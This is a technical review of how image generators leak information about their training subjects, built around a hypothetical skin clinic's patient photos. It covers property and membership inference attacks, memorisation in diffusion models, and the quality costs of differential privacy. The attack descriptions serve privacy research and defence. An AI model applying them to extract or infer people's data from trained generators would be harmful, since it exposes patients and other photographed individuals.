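A faithful generator has to reproduce the proportions in its data. If 35% of the clinic's patients have acne scars and only 5% of the generated faces do, the generator has learned badly, and its FID will probably be worse. On this view, the clinic published a summary of its patients when it published the faces, so it has no grounds to object when someone infers the proportions from them. By the counterfactual definition, almost nothing has leaked about any single patient, because removing one of 5,000 people changes a share by at most about 0.02 percentage points, far too little for any of these attacks to detect.

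The counterargument is that the clinic didn't need to reproduce the true share of patients from an ethnic minority to show students what skin diseases look like. Students might learn more from a set in which every skin tone was equally common. The clinic revealed the true share only because ordinary training preserves every proportion in the training images, whether or not it is useful.

Suri and Evans accept that the attack is hard to distinguish from the purpose of statistical learning. Their game helps by making people state which facts are already public and which the outsider is trying to learn. An estimate that 35% of patients have acne scars reveals little if everyone knows that the figure is about 35% in skin clinics generally, but more if the usual figure is 15%. The baseline should therefore be the best guess from public statistics, rather than the random number between 0% and 100%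 that Luo and colleagues used.

It seems reasonable to call a proportion leaked when the owner meant to keep it private, the generator's purpose did not require it, and public sources would not have revealed it. By this standard, the proportion of the clinic's patients who belong to an ethnic minority could be a leak, but the fact that rosacea is more common in middle age would not be.

### When a group fact harms a person

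The share of a group that has an attribute reveals something about each member when an attacker knows who belongs to the group. Suppose a factory sends 12 workers to a clinic after a chemical spill, and the clinic trains a generator on only their photographs. If two thirds of the generated faces have burns, a manager who knows which workers went can conclude that each of them probably has burns. If all of the faces do, the manager can conclude that all 12 workers do. But the experiments provide little evidence about groups this small, since Hu and Pang estimated shares only for training sets of at least 1,000 photographs. A generator trained on 12 people might well copy their photographs outright, which would be a worse leak.

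A large group can be exposed in the same way if nearly everyone in it has the attribute. A rare attribute can identify someone even if the attacker has no list of members. For example, if the generated faces show that the clinic has treated someone with albinism, and only one person in the district has albinism, the neighbours can work out who the patient is.

Attackers can also use a group's share of the training data to improve their guesses about who was in it. Zhou and colleagues adjusted their membership test to flag women more readily for a network whose training images were 30% men, and the test's AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The adjustment adds no information about any particular woman, since it treats all women alike, whether or not the developer used their photographs. It could still help an attacker correctly identify people in the training data more often, but it could also lead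 the attacker to wrongly accuse more people.

### Using the same test as an audit

Outsiders can use property inference to check a generator for bias. Suppose a hospital wants to train a skin cancer detector on pictures from the clinic's generator. Without the clinic's photographs or cooperation, the hospital can label a few hundred of the generated pictures and find out whether dark skin is so rare that the detector would probably fail on dark-skinned patients.

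The audit measures what the generator produces, which is what the hospital needs to know. It is less useful to a regulator who wants to know whom the clinic photographed, because a defence such as PriSampler makes any training set look balanced. While protecting a minority's privacy, the defence can also hide the fact that the clinic treated few people from that minority.

Counting one attribute at a time can also miss a bias that someone has planted. Luo and colleagues simulated a dishonest owner who selects training pictures so that gender is correlated with another label. They then trained a classifier on the generated faces to predict CelebA's "attractive" label. In one test, with half of the training pictures selected this way, the classifier lost less than 3% of its accuracy, but the gap between how often it called men and women attractive grew by 30 percentage points. Such a training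 set can contain equal numbers of women and men, so to detect the bias, an auditor would have to count women separately among the faces with and without the label.

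## Does a more expressive model leak more, and about whom?

An accurate generator necessarily reveals the proportions of its training set. If accuracy also exposed individual faces, the clinic would have to choose between good pictures and its patients' privacy. But expressiveness covers several properties, and some can improve without increasing leakage.

### Realism, coverage and capacity

Realism is how much a single generated picture looks like a photograph. Researchers often measure it by turning generated and real pictures into embeddings with a neural network, then calculating the share of generated pictures that lie close to a real one. Coverage is how much of the variety in real pictures the generator can produce. Its usual measure is recall, the share of real pictures that lie close to a generated one. A generator that produces the same flawless face every time scores well on realism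 but has a recall near zero. Capacity is the range of functions that the generator's network can represent, and researchers usually report it as the number of weights (parameters).

A generator that only copied its training photographs would produce perfectly realistic images. If the tester used those same photographs as the real images for comparison, the generator would also get perfect scores for recall and for FID, which combines realism and variety in one number.

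FID can reveal wholesale copying when the reference set is larger than the training set. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained a diffusion model on 16,384 CIFAR-10 pictures and calculated FID against all 60,000. The score improved until the model began to copy, then got worse, because copies of 16,384 pictures are less varied than the full 60,000. A few copied patients would not affect FID in this way. Recall hardly changes when a generator leaves out a rare patient. If the clinic's generator can't draw one patient in 5,000, its recall falls by 0.02 percentage points.

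### Why a perfect diffusion model could only copy

At each denoising step, a diffusion model in effect estimates the clean picture behind a noisy one. The squared error is smallest when the estimate is an average of all the clean pictures that could be behind it, weighted by how likely each one is. During training, the only candidates are the training photographs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The best estimate for a noisy picture $x_t$ is therefore

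$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_t - a_t x_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\lVert x_t - a_t x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\right)}$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise and $a_t$ is the strength at which the original picture remains.

Two training photographs might have squared distances of 10 and 12 from the noisy picture. When $\sigma_t^2$ is 10, the first gets 52% of the weight and the second 48%, so the estimate is a blend. When $\sigma_t^2$ is 0.1, the first gets more than 99.99%. The noise falls to almost nothing by the end of the process, so the finished picture is one of the training photographs. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, note that this outcome is inevitable unless the number of training pictures grows exponentially with the number of pixels, which would require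 far more pictures than any collection holds.

### Capacity, training time and the size of the data

A network needs a lot of capacity to represent a separate pull toward every training photograph. If the training set is too large for this, the network learns a smooth function that depends little on the particular photographs, and it would not copy them however long it trained. With fewer photographs, the network can copy them if training runs long enough.

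Bonnaire and colleagues measured how long a network trains before it starts copying its training images. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 CelebA faces, shrunk to 32 by 32 grey pixels. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training face was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A network with 4 million parameters reached its best FID after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of faces. Copies appeared later, after roughly 300 steps for each face in the training set. For 5,000 faces that would be 1.5 million steps, which leaves a long period when the pictures are good and none are copies. With about 330 faces, copies would start to appear at about the same time as the network reached its best FID.

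Larger sets still delayed copying when the researchers used every photograph in every step, so the delay doesn't occur only because the network sees each photograph less often. A better explanation is that neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before irregular ones. The smooth part of the ideal estimate is nearly the same for any large sample of faces. The irregular part consists of pulls toward particular photographs, and each pull acts only in a small region when the noise is low. Favero and colleagues show mathematically, for a simplified kind of model, that the time needed to learn these pulls grows at least in proportion to the number of photographs.

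Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the number of parameters from 1 million to 16 million by changing the network's width. Doubling the width halved both the time the network took to make good pictures and the time it took to start copying. Suppose the clinic trains the network with 4 million parameters on 5,000 faces for a million steps, which is too few for it to start copying. If the clinic doubles the width but not the number of steps, copies should appear from about step 750,000. If it also cuts training to 500,000 steps, it should get good pictures and no copies.

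A model large enough to memorise its training pictures does not necessarily copy them. The largest CIFAR-10 models in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* had about 500 million parameters, far more than they needed for memorisation. When training ran to the end, between 1% and 100% of their outputs were copies, with the highest rates for the smallest training sets. The model trained on 16,384 pictures produced no copies and had an FID of 5.4 when training was stopped just before copying began. When Favero and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on part of LAION, copying again began only later in training.

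Developers can look for the right time to stop training by tracking the model's error on held-out pictures, which starts to rise as the model begins to memorise. Favero and colleagues tested what stopping early protects by training two models on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces. Given the same starting noise, the two models produced nearly identical faces until they began copying their training images. Before that point, the models were close to ideal by the counterfactual definition, because their output hardly depended on whose photographs were in the training set.

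Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* that their two models, also trained on separate sets of CelebA faces, began to diverge before either model's held-out error rose. They explain that a network learns much the same coarse structure from any sample, but relies increasingly on its particular training photographs for finer features, even while its pictures are still improving overall. A model stopped at its lowest held-out error may therefore already be taking details such as moles and scars from individual people. The one-third rule would not reveal this, because it compares whole pictures.

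### Does a model copy ordinary or unusual faces first?

A patient will want to know her own risk as well as when copying begins. Many researchers have expected models to memorise unusual pictures first. Once a model has learned the general patterns, most of its remaining error comes from pictures that don't fit them, so these should have the most influence on further training. Earlier studies found this in classifiers.

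Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found the opposite in diffusion models. In their artificial grammar, some rules were much more common than others, so they could calculate exactly how likely each training string was. The models copied strings made of common pieces earlier than strings made of rare ones. Repetition of whole strings cannot explain this, because all 20,000 training strings were different. But when only the choice at the top of the grammar, which corresponds roughly to the class of a picture, was uneven, the models did not copy common strings earlier.

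They then trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10,000 CelebA photographs, 64 pixels wide. At a series of checkpoints they generated 50,000 pictures and recorded when a copy of each photograph first appeared, using the one-third rule. To score how common a photograph was, they used 38 of CelebA's 40 labels. They dropped "wearing a necklace", because cropping had removed the necklaces, and "mouth slightly open", because the labels were unreliable. The score has the form

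$$\log p(\sigma) = \sum_i h_i \sigma_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, \sigma_i \sigma_j + \text{constant},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is 1 if the person has attribute $i$ and −1 if not. The number $h_i$ reflects how common the attribute is, and $J_{ij}$ reflects how often two attributes occur together. Baldness is the rarest attribute, but it lowers the score less for a man than for a woman.

The model copied photographs with common combinations of attributes earlier in training than those with less common ones. By the end of training, 29.2% of its output was copies. A model trained on only 1,000 photographs reached 98%. It also copied common combinations earlier, though less regularly than the models trained on strings.

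Copying also began with parts of training examples. In the grammar, the models overproduced pieces of training strings before they produced any whole ones, starting with the most common pieces. On CelebA, the generated faces shifted toward common attributes after image quality had become good and before the model copied many whole photographs. The evidence from faces is weaker because a classifier with an average accuracy of 90.6% labeled their attributes, and because an excess of common attributes does not show that the model took any of them from a particular person.

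Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues compared the model with a smaller one of 63 million parameters. The larger model had started to copy after 10,000 passes through the data, while the smaller one was only starting after 125,000 and copied more slowly. But the smaller model also overproduced common features for longer. A clinic that chose it for privacy would get fewer copies of whole photographs, but also less variety. In the grammar, the smallest model produced few whole strings from its training set but still reproduced many pieces of them.

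More varied training data delayed copying. Rare features delayed it more when they determined the overall kind of string than when they determined small details. If the same holds for faces, adding patients with unusual conditions would give the other patients some protection from being copied.

### Isolated photographs

Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their theory depends on how many training pictures one would expect near a given point:

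$$\text{expected neighbours} = n \times p_{\text{in}}(x)$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is the probability that a random picture falls within a certain distance of $x$. Suppose one face in 500 is that close to a patient's. She then has about ten neighbours among the clinic's 5,000 patients, and the model can blend them into new faces. If only one face in 50,000 is that close, the expected number of neighbours is 0.1, and the model can produce a face like hers only by copying her photograph. The change from blending to copying is abrupt in the idealised theory, which assumes a very large number of pixels, but it was gradual in experiments.

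One study trained models on CIFAR-10 and on small greyscale CelebA faces for a million steps each. It measured how isolated each training picture was by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours, then counted what share of the generated pictures closest to that picture were copies. The share was higher for more isolated pictures, and this effect weakened as the training set grew. Models copied pictures of cars and trucks more than those of ships and aeroplanes, which have similar blue backgrounds. On CelebA, they copied portraits of people with hats more than others, because those portraits vary more.

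These studies mostly measure different things. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues define a rare photograph by its labels, while Merger and Goldt define it by its pixels. A photograph of a smiling young woman with brown hair is common by its labels, but isolated by its pixels if she stands in front of an unusual mural. One study also measures when the first copy appears, while the other counts copies after a fixed amount of training. A model could copy ordinary faces first and still copy isolated photographs more faithfully in the end.

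The results for hats come closest to a real conflict. About 5% of the people in CelebA wear a hat, so a hat should lower the commonness score and delay copying. But Merger and Goldt count only the generated pictures closest to a given photograph. If four of the ten generated pictures closest to hat portraits are copies, the rate is 40%, even if those four are the only copies of hat portraits among 4,000 generated pictures.

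The rule for counting copies also affects the results. Suppose a generator reproduces two photographs equally well, each at a distance of 2. If the next nearest training photograph is at a distance of 10 for the first and 4 for the second, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.5, and only the first counts as a copy. The one-third rule therefore detects copies of isolated photographs more easily. Both studies used it. It may exaggerate the effect that Merger and Goldt found, and it would work against the finding that common faces come first if people with common attributes also have closer neighbours in pixels. Nobody has yet applied both definitions of rarity to the same model.

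The number of copies is only part of the risk to sensitive attributes, because people with unusual attributes can lose more from a copy, even if the model copies them later. If eczema is common at a clinic, an attacker who sees a copied portrait of a patient with eczema learns little about her condition beyond what the baseline already gives. But a copied portrait of the only patient with a rare disease reveals something that almost nobody would have guessed.

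### Duplicates and captions

The formula for the ideal estimate also shows why repeated photographs are at risk. A photograph that occurs ten times in the training set appears ten times in the sum, so it has ten times the weight of a single copy. It also contributes ten times as much to the training loss, so the network should learn it sooner. Removing duplicates helps, but even the grammar models trained without duplicates copied some strings much earlier than others.

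Given a caption, by contrast, an ideal model averages only over the training photographs that have that caption. If only one photograph has it, that photograph gets all the weight at every noise level. The clinic may have 5,000 photographs but only one captioned "woman, 52, rosacea and lupus, left profile". Merger and Goldt suggest a similar explanation for real models, in which a prompt reduces the number of pictures that contribute to the result, leaving each one more isolated.

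*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Wen, Liu, Chen and Lyu that some prompts lead Stable Diffusion to produce the same training picture whatever the starting noise. This helps explain why models trained on billions of captioned pictures can still memorise individual ones. Detailed captions give users more control over the output, but they can undo the protection that a large data set provides.

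### Overfitting that differs by attribute

A generator may also retain some attributes of its training subjects more than others, for example by putting one person's nose on an otherwise new face. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built a membership test on this idea in *Attribute-Based Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses on GANs*. They trained classifiers for nine attributes, including smile, hair, nose, beard and hat, and checked how closely StyleGAN, an adversarial network, could match each attribute of a photograph separately. If it matched more than half closely enough, they judged that the photograph had been in the training data.

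| Training data | AUC from finished pictures | AUC with access to the network |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, 70,000 faces | 0.541 | 0.623 |
| CelebA-HQ, 30,000 faces | 0.644 | 0.697 |

These figures are for the version of the test that looks for the closest match. When Sun and colleagues tested one attribute at a time using only generated images, seven of the nine attributes scored near chance for the FFHQ network, but only two did for the CelebA-HQ network. When they also had access to the network, every attribute scored high. An average over attributes can therefore hide one that leaks much more than the rest.

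A serious weakness of the main experiments is that the photographs outside the training data came from the other collection, so the test may have detected differences between FFHQ and CelebA-HQ. Sun and colleagues argue that the nine attributes are distributed similarly in both. But an older test that compares whole pictures scored below 0.5 on one network and above 0.5 on the other, apparently because CelebA-HQ faces were easier for both networks to reproduce. In a better-controlled experiment, they trained StyleGAN on 2,048 CelebA-HQ faces and used others from the same collection as outsiders, and their method again did better than the older test. This supports the idea that attributes leak separately, but not the main experiments' ranking of attributes.

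### Does good coverage of rare cases require memorisation?

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman gave the best-known argument that more expressive models leak more, though he made it for classifiers. Many datasets contain many rare groups with only one example each. Suppose one of the clinic's 5,000 patients has a certain skin condition. If the condition affects one person in a million, a model that doesn't fit her photograph loses almost no accuracy, but if it affects one in 5,000, that model fails on everyone like her. One example isn't enough to determine how common the condition is, so fitting her photograph closely is the safer choice for accuracy. If 500 patients are each the only example of a group that makes up one in 5,000 of the population, a model that fits none of them fails on a tenth of the population.

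Shah and colleagues extend the argument to diffusion models. For a fixed amount of noise,

$$\text{error} \geq \text{error}_{\text{unseen}} + \tau_1 \times \text{error}_{\text{single}},$$

where the last term is the error on training pictures that are the only example of their group. The factor $\tau_1$ is large when there are many groups with a frequency near $1/n$. Memorisation here means a low error on those pictures, which is not the same as being able to reproduce them on request.

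They reply that rare groups are distinct in clean photographs, but heavy noise makes them look alike, so they merge into larger groups and $\tau_1$ falls. Memorising single pictures at high noise then improves a model little. The model sets a picture's overall structure at high noise and its fine detail at low noise, so memorisation may be necessary only for the detail.

Shah and colleagues turned this into a training method. They add noise to each photograph once, up to a chosen level, and keep that single noisy version. The model learns only from the noisy versions at noise levels above the chosen one, and from the clean photographs as usual below it. Adding the noise only once matters because a model that saw many noisy versions of the same photograph could average the noise away.

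The table compares this method with ordinary training. A generated picture counts as a copy if its similarity to a training picture exceeds the strictest threshold for that collection. Similarity is measured with embeddings from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model.

| Training pictures | FID, ordinary | FID, noised | Copies, ordinary | Copies, noised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, 300 | 16.21 | 15.05 | 47.86% | 29.86% |
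| FFHQ, 1,000 | 12.26 | 11.30 | 33.92% | 7.52% |
| FFHQ, 3,000 | 6.42 | 6.46 | 0.46% | 0.42% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1,000 | 50.20 | 47.19 | 25.86% | 5.54% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 3,000 | 40.66 | 39.87 | 6.08% | 4.02% |

With 1,000 faces, the method removed more than three quarters of the copies and slightly improved picture quality. Training only on noisy pictures reduced copies a little further, to 6.49%, but more than doubled the FID, to 25.57. So some of the copying that ordinary training produces on small collections can be avoided without making the pictures worse. With 3,000 faces, there was little copying to remove, and the two methods performed almost the same.

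For models with captions, the method did little on its own. When Stable Diffusion was fine-tuned on 10,000 captioned pictures, the method reduced the average similarity between a generated picture and its nearest training picture only from 0.378 to 0.373. The best existing fix for captions reduced it to 0.208, and combining the two reduced it to 0.192. But the combination also raised FID from 18.18 with ordinary fine-tuning to 20.74, which indicates somewhat lower image quality.

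Shah and colleagues offer no privacy guarantee. Their method keeps pictures sharp by letting the model copy fine detail from clean photographs, which is a particular drawback for sensitive attributes. A scar could pass from a patient to a generated face at that stage and hardly change a similarity score for the whole picture. The experiments also used FID to judge quality, so they don't show whether the models still drew rare cases correctly.

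No training method can avoid the conflict when only one patient's images show a visible feature, such as the blistering disease. By the counterfactual definition, a generator that draws the disease correctly has leaked something about her, though it doesn't have to reveal her face or name. If ten patients had the disease, the generator could learn it without depending on any one of them, so removing one should change little.

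### Three designs with very little data

Medical image collections are often small. *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues, 2026) compares a variational autoencoder, a generative adversarial network and a diffusion model, each trained on only ten images per class. The images were handwritten digits, retinal scans and abdominal scans, all 28 pixels wide.

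To test the privacy of the digit models, they trained each design once with a single picture of a zero and once with no zeros at all. They then estimated

$$\varepsilon = \ln \frac{p(x \mid \text{trained with } x)}{p(x \mid \text{trained without } x)},$$

where $x$ is the lone zero and $p$ is the density of generated pictures around it. A value of 3 means that the first model produces pictures like $x$ about 20 times as often. The comparison comes close to the counterfactual definition for someone who is the only person of her kind in the data.

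With ordinary training, the autoencoder had the lowest (best) FID on the digits, 28 compared with 50 for the adversarial network and 67 for the diffusion model. A classifier trained on the autoencoder's output recognised about 60% of real digits, compared with 40% for one trained on the adversarial network's output. The autoencoder also leaked the most, because it placed more of its output around the lone zero than the other two models. Low variety did not prevent leakage either, since the adversarial network produced only a few kinds of digit and still reproduced the zero.

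Arroyo Galende and colleagues conclude that improving fidelity, privacy or usefulness necessarily makes at least one of the other two worse. Their results show this trade-off in the models they tested, but don't establish that it must occur with every training method. They ran each setting three times, tested one class per collection, and did not test faces. Their ranking of the model designs may also not hold in other settings, since diffusion models leaked more than adversarial networks in the extraction tests on CIFAR-10.

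### Which changes raise leakage?

| Change | Quality and variety | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| More people in the training data | Better | Lower |
| A larger network with the same number of steps | Good pictures sooner | Higher once copying starts |
| A larger network that stops sooner | Good | No copies in the tests |
| Training long after the pictures are good | No better, and eventually less varied | Higher |
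| Repeated photographs | No clear gain | Higher for the people in them |
| More specific captions | More control | Higher |
| Correctly drawing a feature that only one person has | Better coverage | Higher by definition |

More data is the only change in the table that both improves the pictures and lowers the risk, which fits Dai and Gifford's finding that individual pieces of data matter less as the training set grows. The results on network size come almost entirely from diffusion models. Among autoregressive models, membership tests identified far more training images for the largest model than for the smallest, and nobody has shown that stopping training early would close that gap.

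A clinic that fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on images of its patients combines several of the risks in the table, because it uses a large network, a small collection and captions that may each fit only one person. Shortening the captions and stopping training early would probably prevent many copies of whole images, but the patient with the only case of a disease would still be exposed if the model learned to generate it.

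## What does protection cost in image quality and variety?

Stopping training early and shortening captions make copying less likely, but they don't limit what an attacker with a better test could find. Differential privacy does limit this, by adding random noise during training so that leaving out any one record would hardly change what the finished generator is likely to do. The noise also makes the pictures worse, and several studies from 2026 measure how much.

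### What differential privacy guarantees

A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and for any collection $O$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

A result can be the generator's weights or a picture made with them. Suppose a generator trained without a patient's photograph has a 1% chance of drawing a scar on the left cheek. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, adding her photograph to the training set can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%, plus $\delta$. If $\varepsilon$ is 10, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 22,000, so adding it could raise the chance to nearly 100%.

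The term $\delta$ allows a small extra difference, which matters for results that would otherwise be almost impossible. In *From Easy to Hard++*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) set it to $1/(N \ln N)$ for $N$ training pictures. This is about one in two million for the 162,770 CelebA photographs they trained on. For the skin clinic's 5,000 pictures, it would be about one in 43,000.

The guarantee covers every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. To see what it means for membership inference, let $O$ be the results that lead a test to flag a photograph. The true and false positive rates are then the chances of such a result with and without the photograph in the training set. Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Picture the Epsilon*, give two inequalities that every test must obey. Rearranged, they are

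$$\text{TPR} \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, \text{FPR} + \delta, \qquad \text{TPR} \leq 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \delta - \text{FPR}).$$

With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible $\delta$, they give these limits:

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 14.8% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

In the earlier example, an attacker has photographs of all 500,000 residents of a city, 5,000 (1%) of whom are patients. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, patients could make up at most 2.7% of the people a test flags, on average. That limit rises to 99.6% with an $\varepsilon$ of 10.

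The same inequalities limit attribute inference, because they also bound the probability of a correct guess about, for example, a scar. But the limit is loose for common attributes. If an attacker guesses correctly for 62% of people whose photographs the clinic left out of training, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 still allows correct guesses for up to 86% of people whose photographs it used.

### Twenty photographs of one person

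The protection that a given $\varepsilon$ provides depends on what counts as one record. Gong and colleagues count each image as a record, as do most researchers in private image generation. But CelebA has about 20 photographs of each celebrity, and removing a person means removing all of them. Each removal can change the probabilities by another factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so an image-level $\varepsilon$ of 1 becomes a person-level $\varepsilon$ of about 20, and the factor grows to about 485 million.

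The other term grows too. After 20 removals it is

$$\delta_{20} = \delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + e^{2\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{19\varepsilon}\right),$$

which comes to about 145 for an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a $\delta$ of one in two million. A probability can't exceed 1, so by this standard rule the guarantee for a celebrity with 20 photographs is empty.

If a patient has 20 photographs, the clinic would need an image-level $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 to get a person-level $\varepsilon$ of 1 from the same rule. It would do better to keep one photograph per patient, or to treat all of a patient's photographs as a single record during training. Either way, 100,000 photographs of 5,000 patients would count as only 5,000 records.

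### How private training works

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a modified form of ordinary training. A gradient is a list of numbers that gives the change to each weight that would most quickly reduce the error on a photograph. Each training step has four parts:

1. Choose a random batch of photographs.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each photograph, and shrink any that is longer than a fixed length $C$. This is called clipping.
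3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to $C$, and divide by the expected batch size.
4. Change the weights by a small multiple of the result.

In symbols, the change to the weights $\theta$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left( \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i} \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) g_i + \frac{C}{B}\, \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I) \right),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for photograph $i$, $B$ is the expected batch size, $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Clipping limits what any one photograph can contribute, and the noise hides whether it contributed at all.

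Every training step uses some of the privacy budget, so software called a privacy accountant tracks the total used. In practice, the developer chooses $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the number of steps first, then searches for the smallest $\sigma$ that satisfies them.

The formula also shows why the noise does more harm when the collection is small. If the clinic copied the CelebA settings, with the same $\sigma$, number of steps and share of the photographs in each batch, its batches would be 33 times smaller. After the division by $B$, the noise would therefore be 33 times larger relative to the clipped gradients. The published results for CelebA thus probably understate the damage to a clinic's images.

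### The price on faces

FETA-Pro, the method in *From Easy to Hard++*, trains a diffusion model without any public pictures. It starts with information that reveals little about any one person. The model first trains on 500 blurred pictures with noise added, each an average of about 13,000 faces, which one person hardly affects. A small auxiliary network then learns to make pictures that match 10,000 noisy statistics about visual patterns across the whole collection, and the diffusion model trains on those pictures. Finally, DP-SGD trains the model on the photographs themselves. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the preparation lowered the FID on CelebA to 48.0, compared with 153.9 for a similar model without it.

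Gong and colleagues scored the results with the protocol of DPImageBench, a benchmark for private image generation. The protocol computes the FID from 60,000 generated pictures. It also trains three image classifiers on generated pictures only and tests the best one on real pictures kept out of training. On CelebA, the task is to tell men from women. The protocol adds noise when choosing which version of a classifier to keep, because that choice depends on sensitive pictures.

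*DP-SAPF* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same four researchers, starts from public models such as Stable Diffusion. It addresses a problem with DP-SGD, which adds noise to every weight it trains. Where the photographs call for only a small change, the noise drowns out that change. Fine-tuning all of Stable Diffusion 1.5's attention layers in the usual low-rank form ruined the model, with an FID of 447.7 at an $\varepsilon$ of 10. DP-SAPF uses noisy measurements to find which blocks of weights have the largest gradients, then fine-tunes only those.

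| Method and starting point | Face width in pixels | Measure | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 10$ | No privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FETA-Pro, no public pictures | 32 | FID | 48.0 | 20.0 | 7.0 |
| | | Accuracy | 90.0% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| DP-SAPF, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 256 | FID | 25.0 | 23.6 | 19.2 |
| | | Accuracy | 84.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% |
| DP-SAPF, Realistic-v6 | 256 | FID | 23.5 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
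| | | Accuracy | 88.5% | 92.1% | 95.0% |

FIDs for faces of different sizes are not comparable, so only the figures within a row show the effect of privacy protection. For FETA-Pro, an $\varepsilon$ of 10 nearly triples the FID but barely lowers accuracy. The small drop in accuracy reflects how easy the task is more than how good the pictures are. Always answering "woman" would be right about 60% of the time, and a blurry face is often enough to do much better. A classifier trained on the real photographs reached 97.7%.

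Protection degrades larger face images far more. With an $\varepsilon$ of 10, FETA-Pro's accuracy fell from 95.2% at 32 pixels to 90.4% at 64 and 73.4% at 128, where the FID was 146.3. The method works well at 32 pixels, but a mole would cover less than a pixel at that size, so the clinic could not use these images to teach dermatology.

DP-SAPF produces faces of a useful size, but its accuracy is less impressive when compared with a control. Gong and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 89.6% before any fine-tuning on CelebA. Private fine-tuning raised that to only 90.2% at an $\varepsilon$ of 10, and lowered it to 84.2% at an $\varepsilon$ of 1. It did improve the FID, from 110.0 to about 24, which means the images looked much more like CelebA's.

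Medical pictures are a harder test because public models have learned less about them. On retinal scans in four categories, accuracy with Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 46.2% at an $\varepsilon$ of 10 and only 50.3% without privacy noise, so most of the loss came from starting with an unsuitable model. But on microscope pictures of tissue, 32 pixels wide, FETA-Pro reached 84.0% accuracy at finding tumours at an $\varepsilon$ of 1, and 86.3% without noise.

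The stated values of $\varepsilon$ are also slightly too low. Developers try many settings and keep the best, and each trial on the sensitive photographs leaks a little more information. FETA-Pro, like other methods, does not count this extra leakage in $\varepsilon$, although its results depend heavily on the settings. On handwritten digits, different ways of dividing the same privacy budget gave accuracies from 90.7% to 97.3%.

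Both studies call an $\varepsilon$ of 10 a practical balance between quality and privacy, because the pictures improve little beyond it. That reason concerns only quality, and the table of true positive rates shows that an $\varepsilon$ of 10 rules out almost nothing. People who accept this value are relying on known attacks doing much worse than the theory allows, which may well be true but isn't part of the guarantee.

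### Public photographs outside the guarantee

DP-SAPF's guarantee covers only the fine-tuning pictures. Stable Diffusion had already learned from web photographs of real people, and private fine-tuning doesn't protect those photographs. Some of these people may also be in the fine-tuning set, since CelebA shows celebrities whose photographs are all over the web. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the public model's training pictures may overlap with the sensitive ones, so they compare methods only on the same public model. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't protect the web photographs of someone in both sets.

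Training without public pictures also lowers image quality. In a comparison on 32-pixel CelebA faces with an $\varepsilon$ of 1, FETA-Pro, which uses none, had an FID of 48.0, while a method that first trained on selected ImageNet pictures reached 12.3. The accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.0% and 90.8%, so starting from public pictures made the faces much better but hardly more useful for this one task.

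A clinic could avoid the problem by starting from public pictures without people in them, or from portraits whose subjects agreed to this use.

### Adding the noise when pictures are made

*Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (Cheng, Kim and Park, 2026) describes a method that protects the released images, rather than a model's weights as private training does, without training any model on the sensitive photographs.

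Cheng and colleagues start from the ideal estimate for a noisy picture, which is a weighted average of the training photographs and can be calculated directly. They clip each photograph's contribution so that no single one can shift the average far. A diffusion model already adds random noise at most sampling steps, and in their method that noise also hides the contribution of any one photograph.

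For a step at noise level $t$, the privacy cost is

$$\mu_t = \frac{2C}{\beta n} \sqrt{\frac{2\,\Delta t}{t^3}},$$

where $n$ is the number of photographs, $\Delta t$ is the size of the step and $\beta$ is a fixed constant. The cost of a whole series of steps is the square root of the sum of the squared $\mu_t$. Because $t$ falls as the picture becomes clearer, the last steps are by far the most expensive. With all the data in every step, a single recognisable picture used up an $\varepsilon$ of about 200. Stopping early enough for an $\varepsilon$ of 1 left a picture that looked like pure noise.

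Cheng and colleagues made two changes to reduce the loss of quality and variety. They generate each new picture from one small random sample of the photographs and keep that sample throughout, because drawing a fresh one at every step would pull the picture toward one subject and then another. They also stop the private process partway and finish the picture with an ordinary diffusion model trained on public pictures, which uses no further privacy budget.

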